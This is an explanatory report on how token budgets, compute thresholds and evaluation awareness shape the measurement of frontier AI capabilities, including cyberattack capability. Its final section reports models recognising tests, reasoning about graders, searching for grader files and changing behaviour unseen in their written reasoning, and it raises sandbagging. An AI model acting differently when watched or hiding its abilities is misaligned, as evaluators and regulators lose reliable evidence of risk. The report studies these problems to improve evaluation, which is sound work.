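McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether the effect extends beyond computer security. They tested six models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, with the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line
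- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions

They also drew on AISI's earlier results from two security tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens.

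On the five main benchmarks, an agent could submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to 999 times. In one condition, it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been received. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. To avoid wasting tokens, a separate model ended the run if it judged that the agent had submitted the same answer three times in a row.

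McFadyen and colleagues did not need a new run for each budget. They let the runs go on for as long as the rules allowed and recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. If run i reached its best score sᵢ after κᵢ tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve plots the average of these scores over all runs against t. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The curve rises to 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 3 million and 75% at 8 million. An evaluator with a cap of 2 million would have reported 25%.

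This calculation assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. METR (2026), in a note on measuring agents' ability, observes that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that an agent that knows its budget may too. An agent that knows it has 2 million tokens could therefore do somewhat better than it would in the first 2 million tokens of a longer run. METR does not know how large this effect is.

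The curve also shows whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the height of the curve. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase. They describe the remaining growth as weak if g is below 1. In AISI's illustration, the last doubling adds 5.4 points, so g is about 18 and the curve is far from flat even at 50 million tokens.

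A limit of 1 point per tenfold increase is strict because it allows a rise of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, or three more successes in a thousand runs. Chance could easily put a curve on either side of that limit, so a slope slightly above 1 means little, but a slope of 18 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Gains by benchmark

The table gives the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found when they raised the token budget from each benchmark's usual published level to their own cap. Where published budgets varied, the table uses the largest. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the budget increased much more for some benchmarks than for others.

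| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

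TerminalBench's gain looks small because its usual budget was already close to the cap. For each tenfold increase in budget, it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro was closer to levelling off. A tighter cap would have hidden much more capability on both software benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 account of this and related work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two by about 25%.

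The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied between models by nearly as much as its average. The models also differed widely on Humanity's Last Exam.

In computer security, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag suite at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at an early stage of the attack and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of it. A plateau is therefore reassuring only if the model's performance is also low.

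Even a flat curve of performance against spending may not be reassuring. *Beyond Success Rate*, another 2026 study of security agents, replayed finished runs with lower spending limits to see how much each model had gained from its last dollars. It found almost no gain for DeepSeek v4 Pro on one set of exercises, but the original run had a low limit, which left little to replay. The flat curve therefore doesn't show how the model would perform with a large budget.

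HealthBench is the clearest case in which lengthening a single attempt did not help, since every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The other three benchmarks gained between 3 and 6 points. Counting the best of ten answers is fair only if the user can tell which one is best, and somebody seeking medical or biological advice often cannot.

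Readers often lack the information to judge whether a published score has this problem. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including developers' own reports on their models, and found that 69% did not state a token budget and 93% did not state a turn limit.

### What newer models do with the extra tokens

A fixed budget would be less of a problem if newer models only needed fewer tokens to do the same work. Their curves would shift to the left, and the progress would be visible even with a small budget. METR notes that a measure of efficiency would then be enough to compare generations of models. To test whether this happens, McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how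 often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks analysed, which exclude The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty lay within a model's reach rose by 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag suite, 63 on FrontierMath, and only about 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

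Efficiency improved less evenly. On the capture-the-flag suite, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for the tasks each could solve, and on TerminalBench about two thirds as many. There was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These comparisons may understate the improvement because newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, but the results were similar for tasks that every model could solve.

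Newer models gained most from doing things that older models could not do at all, often late in a long run, so an evaluator who keeps the old budget will miss more capability with each generation. The effect is strongest in computer security, where newer models also gained more points from each tenfold increase in tokens.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

The token budget also affects the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses a rate of 80%. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models from spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were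 well above this trend.

AISI later recalculated the horizons with larger budgets and reported that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. For models from the preceding year, the trend was also about 60% steeper. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon would roughly triple under the large cap in the time it takes to double under the small one (2^1.6 ≈ 3.0). A government that planned its defences around the first trend would have had noticeably less time than it thought.

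Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

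Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates a model getting better by thinking longer from a task needing more tokens because it is larger. A large software project takes more tokens than a small one because there is more to write, just as it takes a person more hours. The distinction matters for forecasting how much extra thinking can improve a model's performance on a given problem. It matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because if an attack takes 30 million tokens to carry out, a test that stops at 2.5 million will record a failure whichever reason explains the 30 million.

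The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is probably beyond anything AISI had tested. AISI also said then that without the small cap, the models it tested succeeded so often that it could not calculate horizons at all. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, so the suite is too easy for a model like that, and a larger budget would not fix this.

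There is some independent support for the effect in a study by Lyptus Research. The researchers put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with 2 million tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a brief summary of the study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when they reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that increase may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

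AISI had good reason to use a small cap, since it wanted to compare models over several years. The cap does seem adequate for ranking them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with the same private model at 2.5 million tokens and at 50 million. The problem is using a score meant for ranking models to estimate what one of them can do.

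### Where more tokens do not help

A larger token budget does not always improve a model's performance. In February 2026, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* compared METR's own scaffolds with commercial ones. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks with a budget of 8 million tokens. Performance had not clearly levelled off by that point, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

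This is good evidence that 8 million tokens were enough for that model on those tasks, and AISI itself cites METR's results as a sign that its own finding may not hold for all software work. The result does not show that the budget was enough for later models. METR tried the larger budget on only one model, called the result preliminary, and only quadrupled the budget, whereas AISI's security tests went up to twenty times the usual cap. But METR did what the assumption requires by running a larger test when it noticed that the curve was still rising.

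Longer runs can also make an agent perform worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that performance often stopped improving or fell after a certain point. As the record of earlier steps grew, agents failed on problems they had solved with a smaller budget. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but one long run eventually gained less from additional tokens than a series of fresh attempts. Evaluators who use a large budget for a single attempt may therefore still underestimate a model.

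Ruiloba Portilla (2026) raises a broader doubt in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which is mainly about legal limits on training compute. He grouped published benchmark results by half-year and found that in every period, scores levelled off as the token budget grew. The gain per additional token showed no consistent trend over time, which seems to conflict with AISI's claim that newer models benefit more. However, the budget at which scores peaked generally grew, and that alone is enough to make an old cap too small. His data also come largely from question-and-answer benchmarks, where an agent has less chance to try something and see whether it works.

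Feedback of that kind may explain much of the difference between benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget added 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when it did not. Real users have no answer key, so the larger figure overstates what most of them could achieve. The smaller figure is also too high, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

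The objection is much weaker in computer security, where an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked. The same is true of much other work with code. On FrontierMath, where agents can run calculations to check themselves, the gain was about the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without it (11.4). Planning a biological attack is different, since a mistake in a protocol may show up only after days in a laboratory. The evidence from security tasks therefore gives little reason to think that small budgets have hidden a similar amount of biological capability. HealthBench, the closest of these benchmarks to biological advice, suggests that small budgets may have hidden very little, though a test of medical answers is weak evidence here.

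### What would an attacker spend?

Cost is a weak reason to dismiss a success that takes 50 million tokens in AISI's tests. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Costs rise steeply for longer work, though. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Adamczewski, Owen and Rein created at Epoch AI with METR, agents have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code and may use up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. A single task cost $2,600 to run, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, while many software benchmarks allow between $1 and $10.

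Such sums can be small compared with the cost of human labour. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one MirrorCode task for $251, and that Epoch AI and METR thought it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Human cost also seems a sensible limit on a model's spending. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, proposes letting a model run until it stops improving or has cost more than a human would for the same task.

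Most amateur attackers could afford a run of 100 million tokens, and the expense would be negligible for a state-sponsored group like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign. AISI calculated in July 2026 that such a run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The open model GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5, cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

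Irregular suggests judging how much an attacker would choose to spend by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's illustration, attempts of 2 million tokens succeed 5% of the time, so each success takes an average of 40 million tokens. Attempts of up to 50 million tokens succeed 30% of the time, so each success takes up to 167 million, or about $140 at the price of the Opus runs. On these figures, an attacker trying to save money would make many short attempts, so a small budget might seem the more realistic test.

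That reasoning works only if the model has some chance of solving every task within 2 million tokens. The 5% could instead be an average of a few easy tasks that the model always solves and many hard ones that it never does. Twenty-five short attempts at a hard task would then all fail, but one long attempt might succeed. AISI's results support this at least in part, since some tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens. An attacker who wants to enter a particular network cannot switch to an easier one, and would pay the $140.

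The budget an evaluator should allow therefore depends on the threat model, and it goes out of date as prices fall. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown called on developers to revise their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one general index of model ability has been falling about 73-fold a year. If the cost of cyberattacks fell at the same rate, an attack that cost $85 at the time of an evaluation would cost a little over $1 a year later.

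## What happens to rules that count only training compute?

Several rules written between 2023 and 2025 select models for scrutiny mainly by their training compute, so it matters whether training compute still tracks how dangerous a model is. If a token budget turns out to be too small, an evaluator can rerun the test with a larger one, but if a rule exempts a model from evaluation, there is no test to rerun.

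The case for such rules began with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute grows. Models that made fewer errors were usually more capable, and more capable models usually had more potential for harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended in detail the use of this relationship in regulation. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. They also thought the measure was hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute will generally get a weaker model.

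For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 would take about a thousand of them running for a year.

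### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government, report how the weights are protected, share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
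| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, plus a revenue test | Publish information about safety practices | Took effect in January 2026 |

The European duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 delayed other obligations but not these, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. California's law uses both compute and revenue to determine which firms it covers, as Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

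Companies used a related measure, "effective compute", to decide when to test again. It accounts for better training methods as well as the number of operations, so it rises fourfold if a developer doubles the operations and its methods become twice as efficient. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. It describes how a developer made the model, so it does not change when a user lets the same model work for longer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly addressed this by also testing at regular intervals.

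The definition of training compute also contained a period-bound assumption. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later fine-tuning typically added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Ord writes that by mid-2025 xAI had reportedly used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If the 9 × 10^24 model above went through a second stage of equal size, its total would be 1.8 × 10^25, and a rule that counted only pre-training would miss it. The AI Act avoids this problem because it also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

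### Compute in use and compute in training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, described the larger problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025. Reports from AI companies suggested that making pre-training much larger than GPT-4's brought only modest gains, while OpenAI had shown that its reasoning model o1 did better at mathematics when it used more compute on each problem. Ord argued that the consequences depend on whether the extra inference-time compute goes to users' tasks or to producing training data for a developer's next model.

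Compute spent on users' tasks escapes the thresholds completely. Ord offered a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference-time compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform almost as well as a model trained with 10^27 operations, although its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold. Few people could afford that much inference-time compute for every task, but an attacker may need it for only a handful.

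Ord recognised that methods of using more inference often stop helping after a while. He thought developers were quickly raising that limit, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. This comparison is weak support for the example because o3 and o1-mini are different models, so it does not show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

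Inference used for training works differently. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Its network first chose moves with the help of a long search, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search. Within three days of repeating this process, the system won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without search, so the training had built much of the search's benefit into the network.

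If developers managed the same with language models, they could use compute-heavy reasoning to produce a model that is strong without it. Ord had seen no successful example by October 2025. The AI Act would count this compute, but Ord notes that its duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the European market. A company could therefore greatly improve its models internally before the threshold had any effect. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to stay below a threshold.

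### What is a tenfold cut in training worth?

Ord's rule of thumb drew on estimates from before reasoning models existed. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance programme, checked the exchange rate against newer results. (The institute does not necessarily share his conclusions.) He matched published results on four benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He then grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

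The exchange rate comes from one of those benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens different groups of models needed to score 70%. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would mean that a tenfold cut in training compute requires 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much inference. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023. Ord's rule also implies a factor of 25, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.4.

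If C is a model's training compute and T is that of the model it has to match, the extra inference needed is

(T / C)^1.4.

The model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations needs only 1.16 times as much inference to match one at the European threshold of 10^25. To match a model at California's threshold of 10^26, it needs about 29 times as much, or about 16 times if the factor of 14 is right. An attempt that cost $10 would then cost $290 or $160, which most attackers in current threat models could pay.

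These figures are based on every token taking the same amount of compute, but a smaller model usually needs less compute per token. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by shrinking the model and its training data by the same factor, each falls by a factor of about 3.2, and so does the compute per token. Twenty-five times as many tokens would then take only about eight times as much compute. The reduction in compute per token can be much smaller in practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token.

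The formula soon becomes unrealistic for larger gaps in training compute. Raising a model from 10^24 to the level of 10^27 would take about 16,000 times as much inference, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off well before such budgets. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget he examined. Of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day, the larger also scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service tasks. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on hard benchmarks, so small models may be least able to catch up on dangerous tasks.

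This is why Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference makes training-compute thresholds less effective but not useless. Extra inference can make up for a modest shortfall in training, but the model's training still limits how much it can help. He was assessing a proposed international agreement that would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. Those limits leave far more room for error than the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 in existing laws, so his conclusion does not fully apply to those laws.

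The AI Security Institute's tests showed that the flattening is also less certain for hacking, and his data leave out repeated attempts. He had too few results to tell whether the exchange rate is changing. He was more worried about Ord's other route, in which inference produces training data, because falling prices make such data cheap to generate. But no one can tell from public data whether any company is improving its models this way.

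### An agent on a smaller model

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, describes how a harmful system could stay outside the rules. Someone builds a hacking agent on a model below the threshold and gives it a web browser and the ability to run code. With a small budget and no tools, the model fails the dangerous-capability tests. As an agent, it can look for ways into a network, try different attacks and read about newly disclosed flaws.

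The example is hypothetical, but models below the threshold can be strong. Caparelli Piochi points to DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. That comparison can't show how much inference contributed, because both are reasoning models that use a lot of inference. DeepSeek may also have trained its model more efficiently. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a cleaner case. In that experiment, a new way of combining many answers let a Qwen model with only four billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.

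Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. The best-known successes with scaffolds, including Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Naptime helped GPT-3.5 Turbo only a little, which also supports this objection. They reply that smaller models also matter, because as these improve, more people can reach a given dangerous capability, even if the most capable systems still need the largest models.

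Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. Caparelli Piochi suggests that an agent's inference can far exceed the compute used to train the model, which may be true of all users' tasks together but is far from true of one attack. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a run of 100 million tokens on the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. Training took 450,000 times as much, so adding the run would barely change the total, and the model would stay below the threshold.

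A run of that size is also hard to detect. It would take a single A100 less than a day at full speed. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud providers watch for unusual patterns of computation, but doubt that misuse would stand out enough.

Building the agent also doesn't necessarily make anyone responsible for evaluating it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, under proposals the EU's AI Office made in 2025, a company that modifies another firm's model would take on the systemic-risk duties only if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 operations. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so it would fall below this threshold.

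### What could replace the thresholds?

Regulators could lower the thresholds. If 100 times the inference compute is worth 10^1.4 times the training compute, a threshold of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP would catch every model that could match a 10^25 FLOP model this way. But France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By the following April, tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold is out of date because it covers more and more models as training compute grows and misses smaller models that have become more capable.

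Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for those trained to reason at length. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1, but it would also complicate the rule and cover a growing share of new models, since training for long reasoning has become common.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget their service allows and run dangerous-capability evaluations at that budget. According to Ord, the European code of practice already calls for developers to account for inference when they assess a model, but only for models that the law has selected. A declared maximum is of little use for open-weight models, because their users can set any budget they like. Goemans and colleagues propose asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Evaluators could answer that question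 for open-weight models too, though they would have to guess which scaffolds people will invent.

The most direct replacement would be a threshold based on capability itself. Heim and Koessler object that capability evaluation cannot serve as the first filter, because thorough evaluation is expensive and can only be done after a model is trained. Heim repeated the main point in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but still consider training compute the best measure available before deployment. They recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to mark a fixed level of danger.

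Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, likewise wants to keep the thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how people use models. He rated 20 such controls and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

There is still no good alternative to training compute as a first screen. It is much less useful as evidence that a model below the threshold is safe, and Heim and Koessler never proposed using it that way. They warned in 2024 that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks. European law partly addresses this. Recital 111 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of models above it. But to use that power, the Commission needs evidence from evaluations that the developer had no duty to run.

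## Can evaluators still assume that a model does not recognise a test?

An evaluator can test the right model, with good tools and a large token budget, and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether the model states it or only represents it internally. Most early evaluations implicitly assumed that models lacked it. In 2023, for example, ARC Evals treated its agents' failures as evidence that they could not replicate themselves, an inference that holds only if the agents were trying to succeed.

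The assumption was sound for agents that weak, because it is very unlikely that they had recognised the test and were hiding their skill. Shevlane and colleagues' warning that year about models recognising tests concerned what a model is inclined to do. In capability tests, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

A model's recognition of a test makes its capability score misleading only if the model acts on that recognition in a way that lowers the score. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that models recognise tests, and some evidence that recognition changes their behaviour. It was much less clear whether it causes tests to miss dangerous capabilities, because most of the experiments studied behaviour rather than capabilities.

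### From occasional remarks to routine suspicion

In March 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Apollo found statements in the model's written reasoning that the situation looked like a test.

Two months later, Needham and colleagues measured the ability directly in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92.

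Other researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Llama 3.3's internal activations, and the probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones. In August 2025, METR reported that GPT-5 had correctly named the type of METR task it was working on.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September. In about 13% of cases, it told its evaluators that it suspected a test or refused to answer, much more often than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In one case, when an automated auditor pressed it to agree with a political view, the model replied that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty about what was happening.

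Training seems to produce much of this awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, described models that reason about what the grader wants and search for files with names like "grader.py". In one training run, stated awareness rose from 2% at one checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) to 20.6% at a later one. To prevent such a rise, Apollo and OpenAI removed every example that mentioned a test from a small training run of their own, but awareness still went up. Hobbhahn expects the same to happen to any developer who uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result.

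The newest system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, continue the trend. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

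Anthropic also published figures on how often awareness of a test affects what a model does. In its automated audits, one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the probed model's internal activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

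The 43% figure comes from transcripts of alignment tests, many of which deliberately set up suspicious situations, so it is not an estimate for capability tests. The judge also infers the connection from internal readings, and nobody reran the transcripts with the awareness removed to check whether the model would have chosen differently. The main complaint from cheema is that the card gives almost no idea of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

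Evaluators have tried to make their tests harder to spot. In early versions of a robot-safety benchmark, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) puts one or two harmless jobs before each dangerous one. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* replays real conversations with a new model, partly to make the model less likely to suspect a test.

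Such repairs become less effective over time. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. More capable models more easily notice synthetic data, or tool results that contradict each other. Replayed conversations have the same weakness because OpenAI has to simulate the responses of any tools the model calls, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains.

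### Why the measurements disagree

The easiest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model says that it suspects a test, but this count is easy to misread because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, describes a Claude Mythos model that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Anthropic found this only by examining the model's activations.

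The number of comments a model makes about being tested can also rise for reasons that have little to do with awareness. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. Models also voice suspicion during real work. Six OpenAI models did so in 4.6 to 23.5% of runs with real users, compared with 57.0 to 83.7% of comparable test runs. Suspicion is therefore evidence of a test, but some of what researchers call recognition is a lucky guess.

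Asking a model to sort transcripts, as Needham and colleagues did, avoids the problem that a model may recognise a test without saying so. It shows that the model can work out which transcripts come from tests, but not that it does so unprompted during a task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines another weakness of this method in 37 open-weight models.

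On the chat transcripts from Needham's collection, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819 on the same kind of material. Size mattered less than expected: a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason before it answered made no reliable difference.

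Test questions tend to have tidy wording and multiple-choice answers, so a model might identify them by appearance alone. To check for this, Nayan and colleagues then used a set of 5,733 prompts in which some real requests look like benchmark items and some test items look like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both new scores are about what guessing would give, which means much of these two models' apparent awareness had been recognition of format.

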